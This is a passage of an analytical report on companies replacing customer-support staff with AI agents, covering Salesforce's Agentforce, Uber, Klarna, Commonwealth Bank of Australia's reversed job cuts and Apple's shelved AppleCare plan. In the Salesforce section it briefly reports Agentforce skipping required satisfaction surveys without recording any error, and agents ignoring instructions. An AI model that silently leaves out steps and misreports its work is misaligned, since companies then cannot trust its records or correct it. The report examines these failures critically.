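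The satisfaction scores are also limited evidence that Agentforce serves customers as well as staff do. Tableau reports an average of 4.5 out of 5 for Agentforce, and Benioff told investors in September 2025 that scores had stayed steady, according to the trade publication HR Dive. But Agentforce mostly answers questions that the help pages cover, while staff deal with outages and long investigations. Customers usually rate a quick answer to a simple question highly, so equal scores could mean that staff did better on harder work. A fair comparison would give both similar requests. Alibaba's experiment did this, and customers preferred the staff.

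Salesforce also points to its clients. Fisher reports that Florida Prepaid, a college savings plan, uses Agentforce to handle 75% of its calls in business hours and all of them after hours. If no staff are on duty at night, the after-hours figure would be 100% regardless of the quality of the answers. PenFed, an American credit union, uses the software to transcribe calls and draft the record for staff to approve. Handle time has fallen by 10% and work after each call by half. This use is closer to the assistants in the field studies than to replacing staff. Salesforce chose which clients to present to its investors, so these examples are weak evidence about its typical client.

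Salesforce's own job cuts continued on a smaller scale. In August 2026, it told officials in Washington state and California that it would cut 133 jobs in its third round of the year. The Washington list included technical-support engineers. Stan reports that the filings did not mention AI. The company still employed roughly 80,000 people, but that total does not show whether the support team had stayed near 5,000.

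### Fixed rules for some steps

Late in 2025, Aaron Holmes and Kevin McLaughlin reported in The Information, a technology news site, that Salesforce executives were telling clients Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on large language models (LLMs). "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice-president of product marketing. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, she blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions.

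Executives also described "drift", in which an AI agent loses track of its task after a customer asks an unrelated question. Salesforce researchers had seen a related weakness in *CRMArena-Pro*, where AI agents did much worse when a request emerged over several turns of conversation. According to Longport, a financial news service that summarised The Information's article, models given more than eight instructions began to leave some out.

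Vivint, a home security company with 2.5 million customers, told Agentforce to send a satisfaction survey after every contact. Sometimes it did not, and it recorded no error, according to a second-hand account from Cygnus Alpha, a consultancy. Missing surveys do little harm to customers, but they leave some contacts out of the satisfaction score, and the company may not know which ones.

Salesforce addresses this by having ordinary program code carry out such steps. This is less flexible, because somebody has to write down each step in advance.

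Salesforce called the claim that it was losing confidence in language models an oversimplification, according to Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*. Salesforce's position, set out in its *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025), is that language models should work out what the customer wants, and fixed logic should then carry out critical actions, such as financial transactions, so that company policies apply every time.

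The reply is convincing on design grounds, because tests with simulated customers have repeatedly found AI agents breaking rules that code could have enforced. It also fits the help site's experience, even though Slowey said in July that the lesson was to "let the LLM be an LLM". The list of competitors restricted what Agentforce could talk about, and removing it made the answers more useful. The later rules instead restrict what the software does with a customer's account, where a wrong action is expensive.

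However, the reports weaken the strongest version of Benioff's case on staffing. A step that runs on fixed rules works only in situations someone foresaw, so staff still have to handle the rest. Salesforce's executives admitted this to clients within months of announcing that 4,000 support jobs had gone, partly because of the same software.

### A company that sells the tool it measures

Salesforce calls itself "customer zero" for Agentforce, and Slowey told VentureBeat that the help site was meant to be a showcase for clients. Benioff had even considered renaming the company Agentforce, Kahn reports. By August 2026 Agentforce was bringing in about $1.2 billion a year, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch*, which also describes clients unsure whether their data was ready for AI agents. Salesforce's total revenue was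 $11.63 billion in the third quarter alone (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*), so Agentforce accounts for about 3% of sales. Salesforce needs Agentforce to grow, and a story about 4,000 jobs is good publicity for a product sold as a way to reduce labour costs.

Salesforce cites an August 2025 study by the research firm Futurum that ranked Agentforce first among AI help services, but Salesforce commissioned the study. The company publishes weekly figures on its help site, which is more than most companies do, but it chooses and defines them. The eight measures it recommends to clients include resolutions, handoffs and satisfaction scores but not repeat contacts. Its analysts may still track repeat contacts, since Tableau mentions 35 measures.

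In June 2026 Salesforce agreed to buy Fin, the customer-support software company formerly called Intercom, for about $3.6 billion, saying that Fin would complement Agentforce (Salesforce, 2026). Wheatley reports that Salesforce completed the purchase in the autumn and then agreed to buy Cresta, which also automates customer service, for $2.7 billion. Salesforce may have been filling gaps in Agentforce, or it may have wanted a rival's customers. Clients pay for Fin's AI agent per resolution, so Salesforce now has a second commercial reason to favour a generous definition of "resolution".

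### Uber's smaller cut

Uber announced its cut on 22 July 2026. According to the trade publication CX Today, it removed 10% of the jobs in community operations, the division that provides customer and platform support across its services. TechNews in Taiwan reports in *Uber 裁員一成客服團隊，直說導入 AI 就是主因* (2026) that the team covers different business lines, regions and languages. Uber does not disclose the team's size, so outsiders cannot work out how many jobs were cut. If contractors answer some of Uber's contacts, as they do for many large companies, the figure also leaves out any change in their hours.

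Remote workers on the team also had to move to a hub office under the company's return-to-office rules. Some may have resigned instead, in which case the team shrank by more than the announced 10%.

Uber's spokesperson said the company was working to simplify operations, strengthen in-person collaboration and "continue to embrace AI", according to *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to 'embrace' AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. In the announcement, Uber did not name any kind of customer contact that AI had taken over, claim that service had improved, or give figures on waiting times, satisfaction or repeat contacts.

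In an internal memo, Megha Yethadka, who runs the division, described automation as mostly still to come. She wrote that the team had "made some strides" with AI but had become "too complex and siloed", and that Uber needed an effective organisation before it could add more AI. Benioff, by contrast, had said that AI was already doing the work of the people who left. If Uber's software takes longer than planned, the remaining staff have to absorb the work, and riders and drivers wait longer for answers.

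Uber would probably have made some job cuts in 2026 even without AI, judging by its other decisions that year. In June it cut 23% of its human resources division and denied that AI was the reason, according to IBTimes UK's *Uber Cuts 23% of HR Team, Denies AI Was Behind Layoffs*. Around the same time, its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said that productivity gains from AI were not keeping up with Uber's spending on it, and the company limited employees' use of AI agents to a base allowance of $1,500 a month. The Next Web's *Uber cuts 10% of customer-service jobs* (2026) describes a common suspicion that "AI efficiency" can be a label for ordinary cost-cutting.

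Six weeks after the customer-service cut, Uber announced that it would lay off more than 3,000 of its roughly 34,000 employees. The chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, blamed layers of management, too much coordination and fragmented responsibility that had built up as the company grew, according to Nusca (2026), in *Uber will lay off more than 3,000 staffers*. His reasons closely resemble Yethadka's, without her argument about AI, and the share of jobs cut is almost the same. Nusca also points out that Uber's shares had barely risen since early 2025, when the activist investor Bill Ackman disclosed a large stake. Company-wide pressure to cut costs would explain the loss of a tenth of customer-service jobs at least as well as AI does.

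## Klarna: automation first, then more human agents

Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting online shoppers pay later, has published far more than Uber about its AI agent. In February 2024 it announced that the agent was doing the work of 700 full-time support staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality", and Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that the company was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". But Klarna kept the AI agent, and it wanted the recruits to replace outside contractors.

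### The first month

Klarna built its AI agent, which it calls an AI assistant, with OpenAI. The launch announcement, in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, covers the first month. The agent had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before, and repeat contacts fell by 25%. Satisfaction scores were on par with those of staff. Klarna expected the agent to improve that year's profit by $40 million, according to Fortune (2024).

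Many of these contacts were easy. In a 2026 podcast interview reported by CX Dive, Siemiatkowski said customers often got in touch to ask, "Hey, did I pay Klarna?" A month is also a short time to count repeat contacts at a lender, since a customer who gets a wrong answer about a payment may not find out until the next payment is due.

*As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tried the AI agent in 2024 and found it "underwhelming". It recited the help documents exactly and soon passed him to a person, so he thought of it as a filter in front of customer support. He praised it for not making things up. This was one person's test, but other customers may also have been passed to staff. The two-thirds in the announcement counts conversations that the AI agent "has had", and if some of those ended with staff, the containment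 rate was lower than two-thirds.

The figure of 700 looks cautious. Divided among 700 people, 2.3 million chats a month is about 3,300 each. If a full-time worker spends 120 hours a month on contacts, that leaves a little over two minutes per chat. If Klarna had credited the AI agent with the full 11 minutes for every chat, it could have claimed the work of about 3,500 people. The 11 minutes probably included time the customer spent waiting, and staff often handle several chats at once. Klarna may also have left out the chats that were passed to a person.

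In a 2024 CBS News interview, *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Siemiatkowski said Klarna had needed 3,000 support staff on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. A reduction of 700 is 23% of 3,000, so although the AI agent had taken two-thirds of the chats, it had taken less than a quarter of the work. This was partly because its chats were short and partly because staff presumably had other channels to cover.

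He also explained that the $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for support contractors that year and what it now expected to pay. The saving therefore depended on the budget forecast, and Klarna could have achieved it without spending less than the year before.

### The May 2025 interview

Klarna had stopped hiring in October 2023, and Siemiatkowski had become one of the best-known enthusiasts for replacing work with AI. A few months before the company changed course, he told Bloomberg that AI could already do every job that people do. In April 2025 Klarna paused its plan to go public in the United States.

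The following month he gave Bloomberg the interview that made Klarna a cautionary tale, which The Star published as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Cost, he said, had been "a too predominant evaluation factor when organising this", and the result was "lower quality". He did not make clear what "this" was. The article had just described how Klarna saved money in its lean years by outsourcing more of its operations and turning to AI. His next sentence was about investing in the quality of human support, which suggests he was talking at least partly about the contractors.

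Siemiatkowski promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. He had said much the same a year earlier, telling CBS News that people should still have the option. Klarna had now started a pilot, with two people at the time, of what he called an "Uber type of setup", in which support workers log in from home and choose their own hours. He wanted to recruit students, people in rural areas and keen Klarna customers, and eventually to replace the few thousand support staff whom Klarna employed through contractors.

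Ivanova reports that pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. Clare Nordstrom, a Klarna spokesperson, told CX Dive that the company was looking for "highly educated students, professionals and entrepreneurs" who would also report problems with the product. "AI solves the easy stuff," she said, and the experts would handle "the moments that matter".

Such a workforce could help with the busiest half-hours, because a company can ask people to log in for a Monday-morning peak without paying them for a quiet afternoon. This works only if enough of them want to work on Monday morning. Even if the pilot succeeded completely, Klarna would have replaced one group of people with another, without necessarily increasing the number who answer customers.

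Nordstrom said the AI agent still handled two-thirds of enquiries, and that response times had improved by 82% and repeat issues had fallen by 25% since the launch. These figures repeat the ones from the launch (a fall from 11 minutes to 2 is 82%), so they don't show how the service had changed in the 15 months since.

### Who lost work

Klarna's hiring was a pilot with two people, though Gizmodo wrote that the company had promised to replace much of its workforce with robots and was now "on a human hiring spree". Klarna also told Ivanova that it was "very much still AI-first" and that, apart from the freelance support workers, it was still not replacing employees who left.

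Klarna also had not dismissed 700 people. That figure described a workload, and Klarna bought most of its support from outside companies. "Klarna does not employ customer service agents ourselves," Siemiatkowski told CBS News. The company did lay off about 800 employees in 2022, but he said that none of them worked in customer service and that the cause was a change in investors' mood. Those cuts began before ChatGPT existed. Several later reports, including CX Dive's, nevertheless say that Klarna laid off workers when it introduced the AI agent.

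It is less certain what happened to the contractors' staff. CX Dive reports that Siemiatkowski said in 2026 that they had moved to other work for the same companies and that "nobody lost their job". He was describing other firms' employees and gave no evidence. A contractor that loses 700 full-time equivalents of work from one client can move people to another client, let them leave without replacing them, or dismiss them. Investors expected the industry to suffer, and shares in Teleperformance, the contractor now called TP, fell sharply after Klarna's announcement in 2024.

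Klarna's own workforce also shrank, which is probably why people confuse the two. According to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*, it fell from 5,527 employees in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025 through a hiring freeze and attrition. Siemiatkowski has also given the starting point as 7,000. If that count predates the 2022 layoffs, attrition accounts for most of the fall but not all of it. Either way, far more of these employees were engineers, marketers and office staff than support workers, so the halving of Klarna's headcount is almost no evidence about how many people answer its customers.

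Fortune (2026) reports that he expects the workforce to fall below 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year. At that rate, a staff of 3,000 would fall below 2,000 in two years if Klarna replaced nobody, so the forecast allows for a good deal of hiring. The decline has already been slower than he predicted in May 2025, when he expected about 2,500 employees a year later. In June 2026 he gave the number as about 2,700.

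### Costs and staffing up to late 2026

In November 2025 Siemiatkowski told investors that the AI agent was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive. If that was the saving for one year, it was about $70,000 per full-time equivalent, up from $57,000 in the 2024 estimate. If it was the total since the launch, the annual saving per full-time equivalent had fallen.

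Klarna's accounts are a better guide to its actual spending, although the relevant line, "customer service and operations", covers more than support. The table uses figures from CX Dive's reports on early and late 2025 and from Klarna (2026), the company's release for the second quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Customer service and operations | Same quarter a year earlier | Change in this cost | Change in revenue |
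|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $51 million | $57 million | down 11% | up 15% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $50 million | $42 million | up 19% | up 26% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $58 million | $51 million | up 14% | up 27% |

Costs fell in the year after the launch and then rose again. Klarna could save $60 million and still spend more because it measured the saving against what support would have cost without the AI agent, and the company was growing fast. In the third quarter of 2025 it had 32% more active customers than a year before. By the second quarter of 2026 that growth had slowed to 8%, so the cost per customer was rising. Customers were also buying more, however, and the cost fell slightly relative to the value of their purchases. The accounts don't show how much of the increase went on human support.

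Klarna does not appear to publish a cost per contact. The closest figure is its customer-service cost per transaction, which CX Dive reports fell from $0.32 in the first quarter of 2023 to $0.19 in the first quarter of 2025. A transaction is a purchase, and most purchases never lead to a contact. The figure therefore falls when customers make small purchases more often, or when a clearer app leaves them with fewer questions, even if each contact costs the same. The period also begins about a year before the AI agent's launch, so the agent cannot have caused all of the 40% fall.

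The AI agent's workload seems to have stopped growing. In the Semafor interview *Klarna's Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Agentic Commerce, Credit Cards, & Financing Everything* (2026), Siemiatkowski said in June 2026 that it was equal to the work of 850 full-time staff, about the same as seven months earlier. It had risen by 22% between February 2024 and November 2025, less than the number of customers grew in the last of those years alone. Language models improved greatly over this period, which might have let the agent take over more of the difficult contacts. Perhaps it did while the number of easy ones fell, or perhaps Siemiatkowski was repeating an old figure.

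Klarna expanded the pilot, but it is unclear by how much. In the February 2026 podcast, Siemiatkowski said the company was asking its "most passionate" customers to work part-time in support. He said AI would be the cheap service that everybody gets, and human contact would become a "VIP experience", much as people came to value handmade furniture once factories made the cheap kind. Yet he also said that everyone who wanted a person should get one, which is more generous than "VIP" implies and harder to staff.

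*Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that satisfaction with the new recruits was "through the roof". Neither Mitchell nor CX Dive gives a score or the number of recruits. Enthusiasts who know the product may well be better at support than a contractor's staff, who may have to learn about several clients. But the first few volunteers are usually the keenest, and Klarna would need thousands to replace its contractors.

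In mid-November 2026 Klarna (2026) reported 122 million active customers and third-quarter revenue of $1.009 billion. The release's financial highlights don't mention support. On the same day the company announced a personal shopping and booking assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage, also called AI assistant (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). If Klarna later publishes a number of conversations for "the AI assistant", readers will have to check whether they were about payments or restaurant bookings.

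### How satisfaction could hold while quality fell

Klarna said in 2024 and again in late 2025 that customers rated the AI agent on par with staff. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, it also said satisfaction had not dropped since the launch. Siemiatkowski made his "lower quality" comment less than two weeks before that report.

One possible explanation is that the average hid a fall in satisfaction on difficult contacts, but this is hard to reconcile with both claims, that the AI agent scored the same as staff and that overall satisfaction held steady. It could happen if only one of them were true. Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CX Dive that satisfaction generally holds steady when a company automates the right contacts, in Klarna's case the frequent and simple ones. Suppose that before the launch customers gave easy contacts 4.3 out of 5 and difficult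 ones 4.0, and that two-thirds were easy, for an average of 4.2. The AI agent then takes all the easy ones. If it scores the same as staff and the overall average is still 4.2, both must score 4.2, so the score for difficult contacts would have risen from 4.0 to 4.2.

The average could hide a small fall if Klarna used "on par" loosely. If the AI agent scored 4.3 and staff scored 3.9, the overall score would be 4.17, and a company might describe both comparisons as level. A large fall would have shown up in one of them, unless the customers with the worst experiences did not answer the survey.

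That exception matters because surveys miss people who give up and can miss customers who accept a correct but unhelpful answer. Leggett said customers complained that the AI agent gave generic answers and could not handle complicated questions, which fits Orosz's experience of a bot that recited documents. However, she gave no numbers, and Klarna's 25% fall in repeat contacts suggests otherwise, at least for the first month. Klarna also reported no gap in ratings like the one in Alibaba's experiment.

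Klarna's use of contractors offers a simpler explanation. If Klarna had already lowered the quality of human support before 2024 by outsourcing it cheaply, an AI agent could match the contractors' staff without any drop in satisfaction after the launch. Siemiatkowski's remarks would then be about the outsourced service, which the AI agent had equalled. Klarna's response fits this explanation, since it set out to replace the contractors and left the AI agent's share of the work unchanged. Video Highlight's *Klarna CEO* notes on the February 2026 podcast fit it too. In them, Siemiatkowski says that the earlier way of hiring support workers had given mixed results, and he complains about headlines claiming that Klarna was rolling back AI. The notes are machine-made, so their wording is unreliable, but CX Dive also quotes him from that podcast as saying that there had been "too much focus on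 cost".

Bloomberg understood him differently, reporting that cost-cutting "fueled by advancements in artificial intelligence" had gone too far, and he does not seem to have corrected it at the time. He also had commercial reasons to emphasize human staff in 2025. He later acknowledged that the announcement about 700 staff had angered the public, and Klarna still hoped to go public, which it did that September. Leggett suspected that the planned listing had also influenced the earlier emphasis on savings.

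The contractors seem the most likely explanation, though Klarna could confirm or rule this out by publishing scores for the same kind of request before and after the launch. Its praise for the new recruits is also some evidence for this explanation. If customers rate the recruits far above the contractors' staff, and the AI agent only matches the contractors' staff, then the AI agent is also far below the recruits. In that case, the 2024 claim that it was "on par with human agents" was weaker than it sounded.

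## Commonwealth Bank of Australia: 45 job cuts reversed

Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA, or CommBank), the country's largest bank, had its own support staff, represented by a union. Klarna, by contrast, bought most of its support from contractors, whose staff had little say in its plans. In July 2025 CBA said an AI voice bot had reduced its calls and that it no longer needed 45 of its support staff. About three weeks later it withdrew the decision and apologised.

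### The voice bot and the cuts

The bank had begun testing a chatbot called Hey CommBank in late 2024, when it had about 2,400 contact-centre staff, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. A newspaper report at the time suggested that the chatbot would eventually replace many of them. In June 2025 the bank introduced the voice bot on its phone line for customer enquiries. The bot identifies what callers want and passes them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. A spokesperson said the bank was also automating simple queries so that staff could concentrate on harder ones.

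On 29 July the bank confirmed to Reuters (2025) that it was cutting 45 jobs, and said that "some roles and work can change" as it invested in staff and technology. These jobs, cut because of the bot, were half of a round of 90, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*. The round included specialists who answered customers in the bank's online chat, work the bank also did in India. At the same time the bank had about 220 vacancies for frontline staff in its retail division, iTnews reports.

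### Rising calls and the apology

The bank said the voice bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union complained in *We’re disputing CBA’s anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work* that the bank would not supply evidence for this figure, share its health and safety risk assessment or explain how it had chosen the 45 jobs. Union members reported that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal.

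The bank reversed the cuts on 21 August. In a statement quoted in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025), it said its first assessment had failed to take proper account of everything that mattered to the business, and that it had therefore been wrong to call the jobs redundant. It apologised to the 45 workers and let them choose between staying in their jobs, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving with a payment. It also began reviewing its internal processes.

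That statement did not mention calls. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* gives a fuller explanation, reporting that managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months. The union was campaigning and recruiting members at the time, so its account needs support. Some support comes from The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, which cites the Australian Financial Review in reporting that the bank conceded calls had risen. The bank's apology is also strong evidence, because the bank had good reason to avoid making one.

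At the bank's annual meeting in October 2025, Kathryn Sullivan, a former employee who had worked there for 25 years, told its leaders that some of the 45 had been offered different jobs from the ones they had lost, as Rose reports in *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI*. She had spent her last few years at the bank on a team that wrote scripts and procedures for its messaging system, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA’s AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, and she had expected the chatbot to relieve her of menial tasks. The bank had justified the cuts by a fall in phone calls, but her work concerned written messages. The bank does not appear to have said how many of the 45 stayed.

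### How 2,000 calls a week can leave the workload unchanged

The bank's contact centre was taking 50,000 calls a day while engineers were building its new AI system, according to Microsoft, which supplied the technology. That is 250,000 to 350,000 calls a week, depending on whether the figure applies to weekends, so the bot's reduction of 2,000 calls a week was less than 1% of the total. The 45 jobs were nearly 2% of the contact-centre staff.

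Even if the bank was right that the voice bot removed 2,000 calls a week, that reduction alone seems to justify only about ten of the 45 job cuts. At 8 minutes a call, 2,000 calls take about 267 hours, and a full-time adviser who spends 120 hours a month on contacts has about 28 hours a week for them. To occupy 45 people, the calls would have had to last an average of 37 minutes each, and callers whom a new voice bot can satisfy tend to have quick questions. The bank has not published its handle times, and it may have expected the bot to shorten other calls by sending customers to the right specialist.

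Small changes elsewhere would also have cancelled the saving. If customers made 1% more calls, staff would receive 2,500 to 3,500 extra calls a week, more than the bot had removed. If each call instead took three or four seconds longer, the 267 hours saved would be gone. Calls could easily lengthen by that much if customers were annoyed after talking to the bot.

What the figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week means also depends on what the bank counted. If the bank counted every call the bot answered, the figure may include calls that the bot then transferred to an adviser. If it counted calls that ended with the bot, the figure includes people who hung up, some of whom will have rung again. If the bank was comparing calls with its forecast, the bot could have cut calls by 2,000 a week while the total rose, because the total would have risen further without it. The union called the bank's claim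 "an outright lie", but in that last case both sides could have been right about the calls.

The bank would still have been wrong to think it no longer needed the staff. Advisers have to answer the calls that arrive, whatever the forecast was, and a bot that slows the growth in work reduces future hiring but doesn't make current staff unnecessary. The bank's reported admission suggests that it treated the rise in calls as temporary and the bot's saving as permanent. It had little evidence for either, because the bot had been running for less than two months when the bank announced the cuts. Comparing total staff hours before and after the launch, including overtime and the time team leaders spent on the phones, would probably have exposed the problem.

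The bank released no waiting times, satisfaction scores or repeat-contact figures for those weeks, so nobody outside it can tell what happened to service. It used overtime and put team leaders on the phones, which suggests that it was struggling to answer calls promptly, but these measures may also have kept customers from noticing.

### The test of a genuine redundancy

Australian employers can't make a dismissal lawful just by calling it a redundancy. A worker who believes the dismissal was unfair can apply to the Fair Work Commission, and the employer then has a complete defence if the redundancy was "genuine", as the Fair Work Commission's *David Kelly v Automotive, Food, Metals, Engineering, Printing and Kindred Industries Union* (2023) confirms. MinterEllison's *Fair Work Act*, a law firm's guide, reproduces the test from the Fair Work Act 2009. An employer has to meet three conditions:

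- It no longer needs anyone to do the job, because its operational requirements have changed.
- It has consulted staff about the redundancy as far as their award or enterprise agreement requires. (An award sets minimum conditions for an industry or occupation, and an enterprise agreement sets conditions at a particular employer.)
- It could not reasonably have moved the worker to another job in its own business or an associated one.

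In its apology, the bank said the roles "were not redundant". This amounts to admitting that it still needed people to do these jobs, and so did not meet the first condition. If it had gone ahead, it would have had great difficulty defending the dismissals.

The bank's duty to consult gave the union a reason to ask questions before anyone had left. Every award and enterprise agreement now has a clause on consultation about redundancies, according to Lavan's *Redundancy under the Fair Work Commission spotlight*. Consultation does not give staff a veto, but it requires an employer to discuss the change with people who know the work. In this case, those people knew that the phones were busier than the bank's explanation implied. The union argued that the bank had failed to consult properly.

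The third condition had become harder to meet two weeks before the reversal. On 6 August 2025 the High Court of Australia decided *Helensburgh Coal Pty Ltd v Bartley* (2025), a case about an employer that had dismissed employees while contractors continued to work in its business. The court held that the Commission may ask whether an employer could have reorganised its workforce to make room for the people it dismissed. An employer can't simply reply that it had no vacancy, as Mondaq's *High Court clarifies scope of genuine redundancy under the Fair Work Act* explains. The ruling may not have influenced the bank, which in any case would have struggled to show that it had no suitable work for 45 experienced advisers when it had about 220 frontline vacancies.

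The bank withdrew the cuts four days before a hearing scheduled for 25 August, so the Commission never decided the matter and no tribunal has found that the bank broke the law.

### Whether the error would have surfaced without a union

The bank's managers would have discovered the staff shortage anyway, because they were arranging the overtime. But they could have let the 45 workers leave and then filled some of the vacancies, extended the overtime or moved more work to India. In that case, customers and shareholders would not have heard about a mistake, and the 45 would not have got their jobs back.

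An adviser acting alone would have had little chance of proving the error. One person can see a long queue but can't tell whether one team is having a bad week or queues are growing across the bank. The union collected reports from many staff, and when the bank withheld its figures, the union could take the refusal to the Commission. In a parallel dispute over technology jobs, the Commission ordered the bank to answer the union's questions, according to the Finance Sector Union's *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues*. An adviser could have claimed unfair dismissal, but only after losing the job, and the bank would have had the data.

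The law gives less protection to workers not covered by an award or enterprise agreement. HRD's *Questionable choice?* describes a project manager in this position, whose employer had no duty to consult. The Commission also does not review which of several employees a company selects for redundancy, so the union's complaint that the bank would not explain how it picked the 45 would have carried little weight in an unfair dismissal case. The call figures mattered far more because they were evidence of whether the work still existed.

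The timing also suggests that the union brought about the reversal. The bank maintained its claim about the calls for weeks and dropped it just before the hearing. It then kept another 11 jobs it had planned to cut, including five in the team that deals with mortgage brokers and other intermediaries and five in consumer finance. The union credits its dispute with saving these too, although the bank's review of its own processes may have led to the same result. Klarna changed course without a tribunal, but it took 15 months and the change concerned recruitment, so no dismissed worker benefited.

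A union is much less effective when the employer can get the work done elsewhere. In the technology dispute, the union said the bank had admitted it still needed some of the roles but would fill them overseas. The bank replied by explaining how the jobs in India differed from those it was cutting in Australia. That is harder to settle than whether call volumes have risen. Many workplaces also have nobody to raise such a dispute, since union membership in Australia has declined from 40% in 1992, as American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports.

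### Contact-centre staff and AI in 2026

The bank kept automating customer support after the reversal. In July 2026 it described a new system, built with Microsoft, that handles more than two million phone and message conversations a month, according to *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026). A central AI agent works out what each customer wants and decides who or what should respond. It passes simple questions to a chatbot and searches the bank's public pages to answer questions about published information. Fraud disputes follow a fixed series of steps. When a customer's words suggest that they are vulnerable, a person takes over and receives the conversation details, a summary and suggested replies. CommBank says it tells callers that they are dealing with AI and lets them choose another channel.

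The bank reports that 84.6% of self-service messaging contacts in May 2026 were resolved within the messaging channel. This excludes phone calls, which probably make up most of the two million conversations, since 50,000 calls a day is more than a million a month. It also excludes messages that customers did not start with the self-service software. The bank has not explained how it decides that a contact is resolved, so the figure may be closer to a containment rate. The figure is of little use for planning staffing on the phone lines, where the 2025 mistake occurred.

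In June 2026 CommBank (2026) also committed a further A$140 million for the coming financial year to digital, phone and branch services, aiming to shorten waits and give customers more access to specialists. Most of the details concern branches, though, and the bank did not promise a number of phone staff. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reports that the bank plans to extend its central AI agent to other divisions.

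Commonwealth Bank's job cuts in 2026 have fallen mainly on technology staff. The bank cut about 300 jobs early in the year, most in technology and some in retail banking. In September it announced another 172 technology redundancies and said it would redeploy 232 people, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The union puts the year's total at more than 1,000 job cuts. The bank says more than 500 of those affected have moved to other jobs there. It does not appear to have published a current number of contact-centre staff, so it is unclear whether the team still has about 2,400 people or has shrunk through attrition.

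The bank now talks about redundancies more openly. In CommBank's *The AI future Australia chooses to build* (2026), its chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote that a large employer should avoid "false reassurance", and that pretending it could preserve every job would be unfair to staff. CommBank's *Future workforce* (2026) describes a programme of training and internal moves, for which the bank has set aside about A$90 million over three years. About 5,000 employees had started a new job within the bank in the previous year, presumably including ordinary promotions and transfers. The Finance Sector Union says it worked closely with the bank on the programme's protections for displaced staff.

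The union is also negotiating a new enterprise agreement and wants it to include a better redundancy process, Information Age reports. The Australian Services Union has told a parliamentary committee on AI that employers should be more open about the changes they expect AI to bring (McNamara, 2026, *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout*). Such a rule would have helped the 45 advisers most if it had required the bank to show its call figures before announcing the cuts.

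## Apple: the plan to replace 5,000 AppleCare staff

Apple shelved its plan to replace 5,000 AppleCare staff before announcing it, and the plan became public only because Bloomberg reported it on 29 September 2026. It was much larger than the job cuts that Commonwealth Bank announced and then withdrew. Apple has not explained why it shelved the plan, and it still uses AI agents on its phone line and in its support app.

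### What the plan involved

AppleCare is Apple's customer-support operation, and also the name of the service plans it sells. In the summer of 2026, Apple made plans to dismiss about 5,000 of its support workers and replace them with AI agents, according to *Apple's new CEO cuts managers and budgets, Bloomberg reports* (Constantin, 2026). Many of these workers worked from home, according to *Apple Shelves Plans To Lay Off 5,000 AppleCare Workers With AI Agents* (Free Press Journal, 2026). Five thousand people is about 3% of the 166,000 full-time employees Apple had in September 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Apple does not appear to publish the size of its support team, so outsiders can't tell what share of it the plan would have cut.

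MacRumors reports that Apple believed AI agents on the phone and the web could take over "some of the responsibilities" of the people it would have let go. Apple evidently did not expect the agents to do all of the work. If they had taken over 70% of it, for example, other advisers would have had to do the remaining 30%, equal to the work of 1,500 people.

To replace the 5,000 staff, the software would have needed to finish about 1.8 million calls a month, assuming each person spent 120 hours a month on contacts and a troubleshooting call took 20 minutes. Apple has not published its call volumes or the number of calls its AI agent finishes, so outsiders cannot check the plan as they could check Commonwealth Bank's claim of 2,000 fewer calls a week.

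Bloomberg reported that the plan was on hold indefinitely and that Apple was not "currently looking to take such a step". Some articles based on its report go further. TechSpot's *Apple's new CEO wants to move faster, cut jobs* (2026) says Apple changed its mind, but Apple could still resume a plan it has put on hold. Apple declined to comment, so the account depends on Bloomberg's sources. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no news that Apple had revived the plan or dropped it for good.

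### The AI agent on the phone line

MacRumors reported in August 2026 that an AI agent was answering Apple's support line in the United States and Canada, but the service had apparently started earlier in the year. Apple's terms of use that took effect in March already covered phone calls, and one customer described a call with the agent on 11 May. Apple therefore probably had months of results from real calls by the time it shelved the plan, whereas Commonwealth Bank had less than two months of results when it announced its cuts.

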